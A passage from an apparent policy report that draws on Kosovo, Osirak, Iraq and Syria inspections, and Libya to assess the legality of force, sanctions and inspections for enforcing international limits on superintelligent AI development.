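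NATO had no Security Council mandate when it bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days in 1999 to stop its forces from killing and expelling ethnic Albanians in Kosovo. The Council had found a threat to peace in the region, but Russia and China would have vetoed the use of force. Two days into the campaign, the Council rejected a Russian resolution condemning it by 12 votes to three. An independent commission led by Richard Goldstone, a South African judge, and Carl Tham, a Swedish politician, concluded in 2000 that the bombing was illegal but legitimate. Buchanan and Keohane, in *Precommitment Regimes for Intervention*, also distinguish legality, which depends on the rules in force, from legitimacy, which is a moral judgment.

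Israel said it had destroyed Osirak in self-defence. On 19 June 1981, 12 days after the raid, all 15 Council members voted for Resolution 487, which strongly condemned the attack as a clear violation of the Charter. The Council said Iraq was entitled to redress but imposed no sanctions on Israel. The American ambassador, Jeane Kirkpatrick, said the United States considered the raid unlawful because Israel hadn't exhausted peaceful means. This left open whether the United States would have accepted the same raid after diplomacy had failed.

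The UN Security Council didn't condemn Israel's attack on Syria in 2007 or the attacks on Iran in June 2025. According to the Center for International Policy's *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint*, the United States didn't ask the Council to authorise its 2026 war against Iran, and had no valid claim of self-defence because Iran wasn't attacking it or Israel when the war began. The American Interest's *The Future of Preemption* (2005) predicted that the failure in Iraq would all but rule out another preventive war, and that international consensus for one would be nearly impossible to win. The first prediction was wrong, but the United States has since attacked Iran twice without a mandate, which fits the second.

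A coalition that wanted to attack an AI project would find it hard to follow the precedent of Kuwait or Kosovo. Iraq had already invaded Kuwait in 1990, and refugees were visibly fleeing Kosovo in 1999, but a training run has not yet harmed anyone. The dispute over Iraq suggests that any Council mandate should set an expiry date and specify who decides whether the target has broken its terms.

### What the Security Council has done about AI

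The Council has held formal meetings on AI since July 2023, when Britain convened the first, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). France convened another on 23 September 2026, where the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face spoke. The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* reports that the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio told members they faced "an unprecedented threat" that none of them could contain alone. His warning resembles a finding under Article 39, but Bengio was there as a guest expert, and press accounts mention no such finding by the Council.

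The speakers' proposals also fell far short of a mandate for force. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Bengio asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them. Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted common standards for measuring what models can do, and secure channels for warnings. Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and building systems to verify compliance.

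Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council to help countries build their own expertise and not to establish "a global regulatory scheme". Russia wanted each state to decide its own controls, according to Shang and Tan's Chinese-language report for Xinhua, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (2026). China called for closer cooperation across borders and in emergencies. The meeting produced no international agreement or common limit on the pace of development, according to *Bez porozumienia ws. AI na szczycie ONZ*, a report by the Polish broadcaster RMF24.

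The Council could go much further if its permanent members wanted to. In 2004, Resolution 1540 required every state to pass laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists and other non-state groups. In 2014, the Council called the Ebola outbreak in West Africa a threat to peace, although nobody had caused it deliberately. It could use the same powers to limit training runs in every country, including those that had refused to sign a treaty. A treaty led by the United States and China, as Scher and colleagues propose, would remove the two most likely vetoes, but Russia, Britain or France could still block a resolution.

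### What a treaty can authorise

MIRI's Article XII would let any member attack an ASI project, even in a state that had not joined the treaty. This might have some legal effect between members, because states can consent to foreign action on their territory. For example, the African Union's founding act, adopted in 2000, gives the Union a right to intervene in member states in cases of war crimes, genocide or crimes against humanity.

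The Union has found this right hard to use. In December 2015 its Peace and Security Council authorised 5,000 troops for Burundi and threatened to send them even if Burundi objected. Burundi objected, and the following month the Union's leaders decided not to send troops without its consent.

A 1960 treaty on Cyprus shows the opposite danger. Cyprus agreed that Britain, Greece and Turkey could each act alone if necessary, but only to restore the arrangements they had guaranteed. Turkey cited this treaty when it invaded in 1974, after a coup backed by Greece's military government, and its troops are still there. Article XII likewise lets one state act alone for a single permitted purpose. It bans permanent occupation, but a state that wanted to stay could say that the threat hadn't ended.

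Even between members, Article XII can't override the Charter, because Article 103 of the Charter gives a state's Charter obligations priority over its other treaties. Lawyers also disagree about whether consent given years earlier still counts if the current government objects. Buchanan and Keohane discuss a scheme in which fragile democracies would authorise other states in advance to intervene after a coup. Their version would let a legitimate government withdraw its permission at any time, because most states would otherwise see the scheme as incompatible with sovereignty. The Security Council could also cancel the arrangement with nine votes and no veto.

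MIRI's draft leaves a state open to attack even after it withdraws. But a treaty doesn't bind a state that has left it unless that state consents. Scher and colleagues cite Resolution 1718, which imposed sanctions on North Korea in 2006 after it had left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Those sanctions came from the Security Council, whose decisions bind every UN member, whereas the treaty's remaining parties had no such power.

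Article XII could still reduce the risk of war between members of the agreement, because they promise not to retaliate against a properly limited attack. The legal case for attacking a non-member has to rest on self-defence.

### The strongest case for self-defence

Scher and colleagues briefly make the legal argument that ASI anywhere would pose a threat to every state, one so large and fast that self-defence may have to begin before the system exists.

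A stronger version starts from the reason for requiring imminence. States normally have to wait because diplomacy may work or the danger may pass, and they can still defend themselves later. That reason no longer applies if a state that waits would lose its last chance to defend itself. In 2012 Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, proposed judging imminence partly by how much harm an attack would do and whether there would be another opportunity to prevent it. He was writing about terrorist groups, but his factors suit the drafters' case well. If an ASI would kill everyone and nobody could stop it once it was running, the last opportunity to prevent the attack would come before training ended, however long the system then took to attack.

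The history of Article 51 gives this some support. Delegates agreed on the text in June 1945, a few weeks before the first nuclear test. They had little reason to consider a weapon whose first use might leave nobody able to respond.

This argument would be persuasive if the attackers knew that a particular training run would produce an ASI that nobody could control. In practice they would have to rely on disputed forecasts, and Article XII requires only credible evidence of prohibited activity. The same reasoning could also justify too much, such as bombing a rival's first reactor because its first nuclear weapon might end any chance of defence. Israel did roughly this, and all 15 Council members condemned it.

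Article 51 also requires an armed attack, and a developer who loses control of an AI system by accident hasn't attacked anyone. The legal argument of necessity fits accidents better. It can excuse a state for breaking an obligation when doing so is the only way to avert a grave and imminent danger. In 1967 the oil tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground in international waters off Cornwall, and Britain bombed the wreck to burn the remaining oil. No government protested, and the UN's International Law Commission later used the episode to illustrate necessity.

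An escaped AI system running on abandoned machines might be a comparable case. But the Commission also said that necessity can't excuse breaking the most basic rules of international law, such as the ban on aggression. Necessity therefore probably wouldn't justify bombing a data centre in a country whose government objected.

### Sabotage and attacks on data centres

Corn and Jensen consider whether the United States could lawfully sabotage Chinese AI research by corrupting training data. They conclude that China's AI development is extremely unlikely to count as an imminent armed attack, so the United States couldn't claim self-defence. They were writing about ordinary competition between states, so their conclusion doesn't settle the question for ASI. But a government that claimed self-defence against an AI project would have to explain why its case was different.

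They think sabotage can often avoid the question, because corrupting data usually isn't a use of force. Sabotage must still respect the rule against intervention, which forbids one state from coercing another over matters the other is entitled to decide for itself. Whether an operation is coercive depends mainly on its purpose. This creates a problem for MAIM, whose milder sabotage is meant to make a rival government change its policy. A secret operation that merely slowed a project might be easier to defend legally.

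More violent sabotage might count as force. Corn and Jensen report that many people think Stuxnet did, although no state had said so. They stress that they aren't recommending sabotage.

Most of the legal writing about bombing data centres concerns Iran's strikes on Amazon's sites in March 2026. An analysis published by Just Security examines how the law of armed conflict applies, but deliberately leaves aside whether Iran had any right to attack the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. That law governs both sides however the fighting started, and allows attacks only on military objectives, such as bases and arms factories. The Intercept (2026) suggests that data centres serving the American military may now have the same status as bomb factories, but it was unclear whether the ones Iran hit had any military use. Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026) calls the strikes likely war crimes.

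The same law would apply to a coalition that had a Council mandate. If a company were training a hazardous model but contributing nothing to its country's armed forces, its data centre might not be a lawful target. Attackers must also take every feasible precaution to spare civilians, and call off an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. Article XII's looser wording on civilian harm wouldn't release anyone from these duties.

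### Accountability before and after an attack

The philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane proposed rules meant to permit preventive force without letting each state judge its own case (*The Preventive Use of Force*, 2004). A state would first make a contract with a diverse group of other states and present its evidence to the Security Council. It would also agree in advance to let an impartial body investigate, after it used force, whether its claims had been accurate and its use of force proportionate. If not, the state could face sanctions.

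States that had blocked action would also be accountable, and could face sanctions if the investigation found that the danger had been real. *Grasping neither war nor peace* (Banta, 2018) explains that they might have to pay for reconstruction or take responsibility for keeping the peace. If the Council refused permission, the state seeking it could take its case to a coalition of democracies with similar procedures.

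Article XII also provides for a review after an attack, but it doesn't require the attacker to present its evidence to anyone beforehand. Requiring this would give other governments a chance to find mistakes before the attack. A short deadline might make this workable even for a fast training run, although the attacker would have to reveal some of its intelligence and the target might learn that an attack was coming.

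Banta describes several objections. The philosopher David Luban thinks a general rule allowing preventive war would permit too many wars, and points out that the proposed institutions don't exist. Others doubt that any review could restrain powerful states unless it had something like the authority of a world government. The lawyer Harold Koh argues that a state expecting a deadly attack has no incentive to use limited force. Buchanan replies that critics are judging his scheme by states' current incentives, which the prospect of review might change.

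The political scientist Michael Doyle developed a similar proposal, in which judges would weigh how deadly and how likely a threat was, whether force was morally justified, and how far each side had respected the law. A high score on one factor could make up for a low score on another. For ASI, the estimate of deaths could outweigh every other factor. A 10 percent chance of killing eight billion people means 800 million expected deaths, which would seem to justify almost any attack. Someone who put the chance at one in a million would expect 8,000 deaths. No panel could be very confident which estimate was right.

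A coalition of democracies looks especially unsuitable as a fallback for AI, because it would exclude China. Buchanan and Keohane themselves later became sceptical of such coalitions, even for stopping mass killings. They expected Russia and China to see such a coalition as a hostile alliance and refuse to cooperate with it, including on unrelated problems.

Banta adds that the scheme doesn't adequately address what happens after a war. He imagines the 2003 invasion of Iraq going through the proposed procedures and concludes that they wouldn't have done enough to prevent the harm that followed.

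Investigators would also have more trouble assessing an AI project than Iraq's weapons. After the 2003 invasion, search teams established that the stockpiles of chemical and biological weapons didn't exist. Investigators at a bombed data centre might recover training code and records, but they couldn't be sure what the finished model would have been able to do. They could still check more limited claims, such as how many chips the site held and whether the training run was as large as the attackers had said.

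## Disarmament under inspection: Iraq from 1991 and Syria from 2013

Outsiders relied on inspectors to keep a weapons capability from returning in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War and in Syria after a threat of air strikes in 2013. The inspectors got rid of large arsenals in both countries, but they could not establish what remained in either. The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons that no longer existed. Syria secretly kept some of its weapons and continued to use them.

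### The terms Iraq accepted

The ceasefire terms in the UN Security Council's *Resolution 687* (1991) required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons, all missiles with a range above 150 kilometres, and anything it could use to make a nuclear weapon, including research facilities. Iraq had 15 days to declare what it held. A new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), would deal with the chemical, biological and missile programmes, and the IAEA with the nuclear one. On the Council's timetable, Iraq would have handed everything over within about three months, but UNSCOM was still at work seven years later.

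UNSCOM could choose which undeclared sites to inspect. Its inspectors could arrive without notice, take samples, copy documents and question scientists, and they had helicopters and the use of an American U-2 spy plane. They also put cameras and sensors in factories that Iraq might convert back to making weapons. Iraq accepted all this only because it had just lost a war, and American and British aircraft stayed close enough to strike.

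### What the inspectors found

In June 1991 IAEA inspectors photographed lorries carrying huge magnets for enriching uranium out of a military base, while Iraqi guards fired into the air to scare them off. In September another team found documents describing the bomb programme, and Iraqi troops kept the team in a car park for four days when it refused to give the documents back. By early 1994 the IAEA had removed all the uranium and plutonium that Iraq could have used in a weapon.

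UNSCOM supervised the destruction of more than 38,000 chemical munitions, some of them empty, along with 690 tonnes of chemical agent and 48 long-range missiles. This was much more than the coalition's bombs had destroyed during the war.

But Iraq had lied in its first declarations. In the summer of 1991 it secretly destroyed many of the weapons it hadn't declared, according to the American *Iraq Survey Group Final Report* (2004). This broke the ceasefire terms, which required international supervision, and Iraq kept few records to prove what it had done. It also denied until July 1995 that it had ever made biological weapons.

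The following month Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law, defected to Jordan. He had run the weapons programmes, and Iraq assumed he would reveal what he knew. It led UNSCOM to boxes containing hundreds of thousands of pages of documents at a chicken farm, and claimed that Kamel had hidden them on his own initiative. It also admitted that it had filled bombs and missile warheads with anthrax and botulinum toxin. UNSCOM demolished the main biological plant, Al Hakam, in 1996.

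Kamel also told the inspectors that he had ordered the destruction of all the weapons in 1991, but this became public only in early 2003. American officials cited his defection as proof that Iraq could fool inspectors for years. They were right about that, but Kamel had also told the truth about the weapons.

### Spying and the end of inspections

UNSCOM borrowed most of its experts from governments and depended on those governments for intelligence. To learn how Iraq was hiding documents and equipment, inspectors began listening to the radio traffic of the security units that moved them. Some of these units also guarded Saddam, so the recordings were useful to anyone who wanted to find or overthrow him. In January 1999 American newspapers reported that the United States had used UNSCOM's operation to eavesdrop for its own purposes.

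Inspections had ended by then. Iraq stopped cooperating in stages from August 1998, UNSCOM reported this to the Council in December, and its staff left. The United States and Britain then bombed Iraq for four days, hitting suspected weapons sites but also the headquarters of Saddam's guards and intelligence services. The bombing is a precedent for Iran's current complaint that inspections help its enemies choose targets.

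In December 1999 the Council created a new inspectorate, whose staff worked for the UN and not for their own governments. This answered part of the complaint about spying, but Iraq kept the inspectors out until November 2002, when American forces were gathering for an invasion. The inspectors carried out about 700 inspections in less than four months. They found no stocks of banned weapons, but they made Iraq destroy about 70 missiles that could fly farther than allowed. They left in March 2003, just before the invasion.

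### Weapons that no longer existed

After the invasion, the US-led Iraq Survey Group spent 16 months searching for the weapons. Its head, Charles Duelfer, told the US Senate in October 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its chemical and biological stockpiles and ended its nuclear weapons programme after the 1991 war (*Duelfer Disproves U.S. WMD Claims*, Arms Control Today). Priest and Pincus (2004), in *US 'Almost All Wrong' on Weapons*, wrote that his findings contradicted nearly everything the administration's leaders had claimed before the invasion, and credited the 1991 war and the inspections together with destroying Iraq's capability.

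RFE/RL reports that Duelfer did not believe any stocks remained, but could not rule out that Iraq had moved some material abroad or kept a little. American troops later found about 5,000 chemical shells and bombs, all from before 1991 and many corroded, that the occupying army had missed in its first search despite having full access to the country.

The mistaken belief before the 2003 war that Iraq still had banned weapons came partly from how inspectors kept their accounts. They compared what Iraq had made or imported with what it could prove it had used or destroyed. The figures never matched, because Iraq had secretly destroyed weapons in 1991 without inspectors present. Inspectors called the difference "unaccounted for", which meant only that proof was missing, but the American and British governments took it to mean that Iraq was hiding the weapons.

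Iraq's long record of lying also made it hard for a clean inspection to change anyone's mind. Suppose, with invented figures, that inspectors would have had a 70 percent chance of finding hidden weapons within four months if there were any. An observer who began by thinking it 50 percent likely that Iraq had weapons should have lowered this to 23 percent when inspectors found nothing, because

(0.5 × 0.3) ÷ (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5) ≈ 0.23.

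An observer who began at 90 percent should still have thought it 73 percent likely. Both observers could read the same inspection reports carefully and disagree about going to war.

Saddam made this worse by wanting other countries to think he had more weapons than he did, as PBS (2004) reports. He feared Iran, which would have learned from a full and convincing confession that he was weaker than he looked.

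The *Iraq Survey Group Final Report* also supports an argument for the war, because it concluded that Saddam meant to resume making chemical weapons once sanctions ended. According to Salon (2004), Duelfer told senators that Iraq had been weakening the sanctions until the attacks of 11 September 2001 changed American policy. Inspection backed by sanctions had disarmed Iraq, but nobody knows how long it would have stayed disarmed if the sanctions had collapsed.

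### Sanctions without an agreed end

Resolution 687 set two tests for ending the main sanctions. The ban on buying Iraqi goods, including oil, would end when the Council agreed that Iraq had disarmed. The Council would review the ban on selling most goods to Iraq every 60 days in light of the Iraqi government's "policies and practices", a phrase that could mean almost anything. Since lifting either ban needed the Council's agreement, any single permanent member could keep it in place indefinitely.

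In 1997 Madeleine Albright, the US secretary of state, rejected the view that sanctions should end once Iraq had met its obligations on weapons. The following year Congress made it American policy to support Saddam Hussein's removal. Iraq might have resisted the inspectors anyway, but after this it had much less to gain from helping them.

The deadlock caused Iraqis severe hardship. The resolution exempted medicine and, after notification, food, but Iraq could not sell oil to pay for them. Iraq rejected an early UN offer of limited oil sales and did not begin selling under a later one until December 1996. Most families came to depend on government rations. Power stations and waterworks damaged in the war went without spare parts.

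The death toll from the sanctions is uncertain. In 1999 UNICEF published surveys, carried out with the Iraqi government, which suggested that about 500,000 more young children had died than if child mortality had kept falling as it did in the 1980s. Surveys after 2003 found no such rise in child deaths, and the demographers Tim Dyson and Valeria Cetorelli concluded in 2017 that Saddam's government had rigged the earlier figures. The estimate still did much to turn opinion against the sanctions while they were in force. A government under an AI embargo could likewise publish figures that nobody outside could check.

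### How Syria came to disarm

On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin hit Ghouta, a suburban area outside Damascus. Arab News' *Syria destroys chemical weapons for first time since 2014* gives estimates of 1,144 to 1,466 deaths. President Obama had called the use of chemical weapons a red line and now prepared air strikes. The British Parliament voted against taking part, and Obama asked Congress for permission, which it seemed unlikely to give. Russia, Syria's main ally, then proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons.

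The United States and Russia agreed in Geneva on 14 September 2013 on how to eliminate Syria's chemical weapons. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention the same day. It did so to ward off the strikes, according to the Associated Press' *Watchdog says dozens of Assad-era chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the convention from The Hague, would run the inspections.

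On 27 September the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 2118, which ordered Syria to give inspectors immediate access to any chemical weapons site. The United Nations' *Security Council Requires Scheduled Destruction of Syria's Chemical Weapons* (2013) records that minutes later the two governments behind the deal disagreed about what the resolution meant. John Kerry, the US secretary of state, said that violations would lead to action under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which covers sanctions and force. Sergey Lavrov, Russia's foreign minister, said that the Council had not acted under Chapter VII or allowed any coercion, and that anyone alleging a violation would have to prove it completely. Any punishment would need another vote, which Russia could veto.

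The removal itself went well. Syrian forces drove the chemicals to the port of Latakia during the civil war, and foreign ships had taken away the last of about 1,300 tonnes by June 2014. An American ship neutralised the most dangerous of them at sea. Air strikes could hardly have achieved this, because bombing a chemical store may release the chemicals.

### What Syria kept

The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) confirms that every declared chemical shipped out in 2014 and all 27 declared production facilities have been destroyed. It also says that Syria's declaration still can't be considered complete. Inspectors had raised 26 problems with it since 2014 and settled only seven. Some of the unsettled problems involved large quantities of chemical agents and munitions that Syria might never have declared.

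The attacks continued, and in April 2017 sarin killed about 90 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun. A joint team from the UN and the OPCW blamed the government, partly because impurities in the sarin matched samples of a chemical that the OPCW had taken from Syria's declared stockpile during the removal. In October and November Russia vetoed resolutions to extend the team's mandate, and the team shut down.

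OPCW members voted in June 2018 to let the organisation itself name the perpetrators of chemical attacks. Its investigators attributed several attacks to the Syrian air force, including one with chlorine that killed 43 people in Douma in April 2018. L'Orient Today's *Syria regains its voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* reports that Syria and Russia repeatedly denied that the government had used chemical weapons. In July 2020 the OPCW gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons it still had. Syria did nothing, and in April 2021 the other members imposed the mild penalty of suspending its voting rights.

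The United States also fired missiles at a Syrian air base after the attack on Khan Shaykhun. A year later, after the attack on Douma, the United States, Britain and France struck three more sites. Reports of chemical attacks then became much rarer, but by that time the government had won back most of the areas where it had used chemical weapons.

### After Assad

Rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, and the new government invited the inspectors in. The inspectors learned that more than 100 sites beyond the 26 Assad had declared might have been involved in the programme. In May 2026 they found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, including rockets of the type used at Ghouta, according to Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). JNS's *Dozens more Assad-era chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) reports that the authorities had arrested 18 suspects,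 including former generals.

Syria corrected its declaration in June, adding a production facility, two storage sites and a chemical used to make nerve agents. The OPCW restored Syria's rights in July. In August, inspectors verified the destruction of 42 bombs, the first chemical munitions destroyed in Syria under their supervision since 2014. Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026) quotes OPCW head Sabrina Dallafior describing "important progress". It also reports that inspectors found more suspected equipment in early November, and that Syria says it has handed over more than 100,000 pages of documents.

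Even a cooperative government can't answer all of the inspectors' questions. Seventy-five undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site near Aleppo after the authorities had reported them to the OPCW, and the army opened an investigation. Inspectors left Syria for several weeks in the spring of 2026 because of fighting in the region. Syria's ambassador to the UN also complained that Israeli attacks had at times completely stopped the destruction work.

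Russia still disputes the findings against Assad. In September 2026 its ambassador accused the OPCW of politicising the investigation, according to The National's *Syria begins destroying chemical weapon materials in break with Assad era* (2026). The bombs and documents have made Russia's position much harder to defend, but they emerged only after 12 years and a revolution that inspectors could not have planned for.

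### What an AI inspectorate could count

UNSCOM did best with missiles. Iraq had bought 819 Scuds from the Soviet Union, and UNSCOM accounted for all but two because it could check Iraq's claims against the supplier's records, which Iraq could not alter. Inspectors could check AI chips in a similar way, because the records of the few factories that make them would show how many there should be. Smuggling would make the count less exact than for Scuds, but inspectors would still know roughly how many were missing.

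Model weights are more like Iraq's anthrax. A laboratory can grow a new stock from a small sample, so destroying many litres proves little about what is left. UNSCOM tried to estimate Iraq's production from its imports of nutrients for growing bacteria, but never settled the question. Inspectors could similarly estimate from a data centre's chips and electricity use whether it had trained a large model, but not how many copies of the model existed, because making a copy uses almost no resources.

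A search that found no hidden copies would also be poor evidence that none existed. If inspectors had a 5 percent chance of finding a hidden copy, an observer who initially saw a 50 percent chance that one existed would still see a 49 percent chance after the search found nothing. Even an honest government could not prove that every copy was gone, so a coalition that insisted on such proof might end up fighting over a model that its owner had deleted.

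This matters most for sanctions. If they ended only when the target had proved that no weights remained, they might never end. The coalition could instead tie relief to steps inspectors can check, such as registering every large cluster, admitting inspectors to it and matching its chips against sales records. It would have to accept that some copies might survive, and rely on the limits on chips to restrict how widely anyone could run them. That is a weaker guarantee than disarmament, and it would not be enough for a model that is dangerous on a single server.

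Inspectors' access would depend on the host government, as it did in both countries. UNSCOM had the right to enter any site, but it still needed Iraqi guards to let it in, and Iraq gave it less access as the threat of force and the hope of sanctions relief faded. The inspectors' rights in Syria looked just as broad on paper. The Chemical Weapons Convention also lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site in another member state, but no member has ever done so. Governments may be as reluctant to use the 24-hour inspections in MIRI's treaty, even if the council approves them.

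Inspectors might find it harder to establish who was responsible for an AI attack than for the sarin attack at Khan Shaykhun. If they had examined a model beforehand, they could compare its behaviour with that of the attacking system, much as chemists compared impurities in the sarin. But further training can change how a model behaves, and a match would identify only the model, which somebody else could be running after a theft or a leak.

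The permanent members of the Security Council at first backed both inspectorates, but later split over whether to lift sanctions on Iraq and whether to punish Syria. Neither Iraq nor Syria could have vetoed the inspections. In an AI agreement, the United States and China, which both have vetoes, would be the main sponsors and the main places to inspect, so an inspectorate modelled on UNSCOM would suit a smaller holdout far better than it would suit either of them.

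## Rebuilding and collapse after coalition action: Kosovo, Libya and Iraq after 2003

Three interventions removed whoever was in charge, whereas the inspectors in Iraq and Syria had to deal with governments that stayed in power. Yugoslav forces left Kosovo in 1999, Saddam Hussein lost power in Iraq in 2003, and Muammar Gaddafi lost it in Libya in 2011. Each campaign achieved its military aim within months. Kosovo then got a working administration, though its status is still disputed, while Iraq and Libya fell into civil war.

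### Kosovo

Yugoslavia accepted peace terms on 3 June 1999. A week later, the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1244 by 14 votes to none, with China abstaining (*Security Council Authorizes UN Presence in Kosovo*, 1999). The resolution gave the outsiders who governed Kosovo afterwards a mandate, which NATO had lacked for its bombing.

The resolution created a civil mission, UNMIK, and a military one, KFOR. UNMIK, run by the UN, acted as the government, making laws, appointing judges and collecting customs duties. KFOR, led by NATO, kept order with about 50,000 troops at first. Dobbins, McGinn and colleagues (2003), in *America's Role in Nation-Building*, compared seven American-led operations for RAND and thought Kosovo had the best arrangement. Every international official ultimately answered to either the NATO commander or the UN's special representative, and the two mandates overlapped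 so that no task was left uncovered. The United States supplied only 16 percent of the troops and 16 percent of the reconstruction money.

About half of Kosovo's people had fled their homes by the end of May 1999, and most returned that summer. *America's Role in Nation-Building* reports that average income passed its pre-war level within two years. But security was worse. The UN took two years to bring its police up to strength, and in the meantime many Serbs and Roma fled revenge attacks. Riots in March 2004 killed 19 people and drove about 4,000 from their homes, most of them Serbs. KFOR often failed to protect the people under attack.

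Resolution 1244 also postponed the final decision on Kosovo's status, while reaffirming Yugoslavia's sovereignty and promising Kosovo substantial autonomy. Russia was unlikely to vote for anything clearer. Kosovo declared independence in 2008, and about 100 states recognise it, but Serbia, Russia and China do not. NATO still had several thousand soldiers there in 2025.

The two missions continue until the Council decides otherwise, so any permanent member can keep them going with a veto. The mandate of the investigators of Syria's chemical attacks expired unless the Council renewed it, and Russia shut them down by vetoing renewal. An expiry date is a sensible limit on permission to use force, but putting one on the administration or inspections that follow lets any permanent member end them.

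### Libya from disarmament to regime change

In December 2003, eight years before Gaddafi fell, Libya renounced its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes and its long-range missiles after nine months of secret talks with Britain and the United States. American aircraft flew out the most sensitive nuclear equipment the following month. The United States lifted most of its sanctions in 2004 and restored full diplomatic relations in 2006.

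Libya's uprising against Gaddafi began in Benghazi in February 2011, and by mid-March his army was approaching the city. On 17 March the Security Council adopted Resolution 1973 by ten votes to none, with Brazil, China, Germany, India and Russia abstaining. It allowed states to take "all necessary measures" to protect civilians but ruled out any foreign occupation force. Two days later French aircraft destroyed armoured vehicles outside Benghazi, and the attack on the city failed.

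The coalition could have stopped there and tried to negotiate. David Richards, who led Britain's armed forces in 2011, later told the House of Commons Foreign Affairs Committee that he had tried to build checkpoints into the campaign so that politics could resume, but the bombing continued. In April the leaders of the United States, Britain and France wrote that they could not imagine a future for Libya with Gaddafi in power. Several governments also sent the rebels weapons or advisers.

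The British government denied that its aim had changed. Middle East Eye's *UK government rejects MPs' criticism of Libya intervention* quotes the government as saying that the objective was always to protect civilians and promote stability, and that military sites were proper targets once Gaddafi had failed to carry out a ceasefire. If civilians were in danger as long as Gaddafi ruled, protecting them meant removing him. But Resolution 1973 had not authorised anyone to choose Libya's government, and nobody had agreed on who would run the country next.

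Rebels killed Gaddafi on 20 October, and NATO ended its operation 11 days later. The rebels' council did not want foreign troops, and no government was eager to send any, so the UN sent a small political mission. The militias kept their weapons, and the new authorities put many of them on the state payroll, which encouraged more men to join. Libya held an election in July 2012, but by the summer of 2014 it had two rival governments and a second civil war. Another war began in 2019 when the eastern commander Khalifa Haftar attacked Tripoli. A ceasefire in October 2020 stopped the main fighting, but the presidential election planned for 2021 never took place, and the country was still divided in 2025.

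Libya's conventional weapons also spread, and UN investigators traced them to more than a dozen countries. Tuareg fighters who had served Gaddafi went home to Mali with their guns and helped start a rebellion there in January 2012. Islamist groups soon took over much of the rebellion, and France sent troops in 2013.

### Whether Libya would have been better off without the intervention

In September 2016 the Foreign Affairs Committee blamed the British government for much of this. According to MaltaToday's *UK MPs place blame on Cameron's Libya intervention for country’s ‘collapse’*, the committee found that ministers had failed to see that the threat to civilians was overstated and had taken parts of Gaddafi's rhetoric at face value. It also complained that a limited intervention had drifted into regime change with no plan for what came next.

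The American political scientist Alan Kuperman had gone further in a 2013 article, "A Model Humanitarian Intervention?". He argued that Gaddafi was about to win when NATO intervened, and that the war would otherwise have ended after about six weeks with roughly 1,000 dead. By his estimate, the intervention made the war about six times as long and killed at least seven times as many people. He pointed out that Gaddafi's forces had retaken other towns without massacring their inhabitants.

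David Cameron, the prime minister in 2011, defended the decision because Gaddafi was advancing on Benghazi and threatening to shoot its people. The Foreign Office added that the Arab League had asked for action and the Security Council had authorised it. *The imperfect nature of the UK's Libya report* (2016), a column in The National, called the committee's report commendable but "critically flawed". Other defenders, such as the American writer Shadi Hamid, compare Libya with Syria, where Western governments did not bomb Assad's army in 2011 and hundreds of thousands of people died. The comparison is rough, because Syria has three or four times as many people and outsiders armed both sides. But it does cast doubt on Kuperman's assumption that the fighting would have ended when Gaddafi retook Benghazi, since the surviving rebels might have fought on as guerrillas.

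Nobody can settle what would have happened in Benghazi without the intervention, but the committee's criticism of the planning doesn't depend on it. Even if the first air strikes saved thousands of people, the coalition helped to overthrow a government without arranging for anyone to guard its arsenals.

The intervention in Libya also made it easier for Russia to justify blocking a resolution on Syria. Russia and China had abstained on Resolution 1973, but in October 2011 they vetoed a much milder resolution on Syria. Russia's ambassador cited NATO's conduct in Libya, though Russia had other reasons to protect Assad, its ally.

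On 22 March 2011, within days of the intervention, North Korea's foreign ministry said that the West had used the disarmament deal to leave Libya defenceless before attacking it. North Korea had tested nuclear weapons in 2006 and 2009, so events in Libya can't explain why it built them. Libya was also far from having a bomb in 2003, and much of its enrichment equipment was still in crates. Still, in 2018 North Korea threatened to cancel a summit with President Trump after John Bolton, his national security adviser, suggested that it should disarm as Libya had.

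Because of the 2003 deal, the militias that looted Gaddafi's depots when his government collapsed did not find a nuclear programme, a benefit the deal's critics seldom mention. They might still have found chemical weapons, since the new authorities reported shells filled with mustard agent that Gaddafi had never declared.

### Iraq under occupation

American forces took Baghdad in April 2003, three weeks into an invasion whose legality most governments disputed. Looters then stripped ministries and hospitals while soldiers looked on, mostly without orders to stop them. In May the Security Council recognised the United States and Britain as occupying powers. Paul Bremer, the American diplomat who headed the occupation authority, barred senior members of Saddam's Baath Party from public jobs. A week later he dissolved the army, the defence ministry and the security services, which put several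 hundred thousand men out of work.

Dobbins, Jones and colleagues, in *The Beginner's Guide to Nation-Building*, another RAND study, use the party ban as an example of how not to do this. It removed thousands of schoolteachers and middle-ranking officials as well as senior officers, and some of them had joined the party only to get a job. They recommend examining people individually. They also argue that an intervening force has a "golden hour", when people are shocked, relieved and unsure what comes next, and are therefore likely to cooperate. Flawed local police under close supervision are then usually better than none, because criminals and extremists will otherwise take over the streets.

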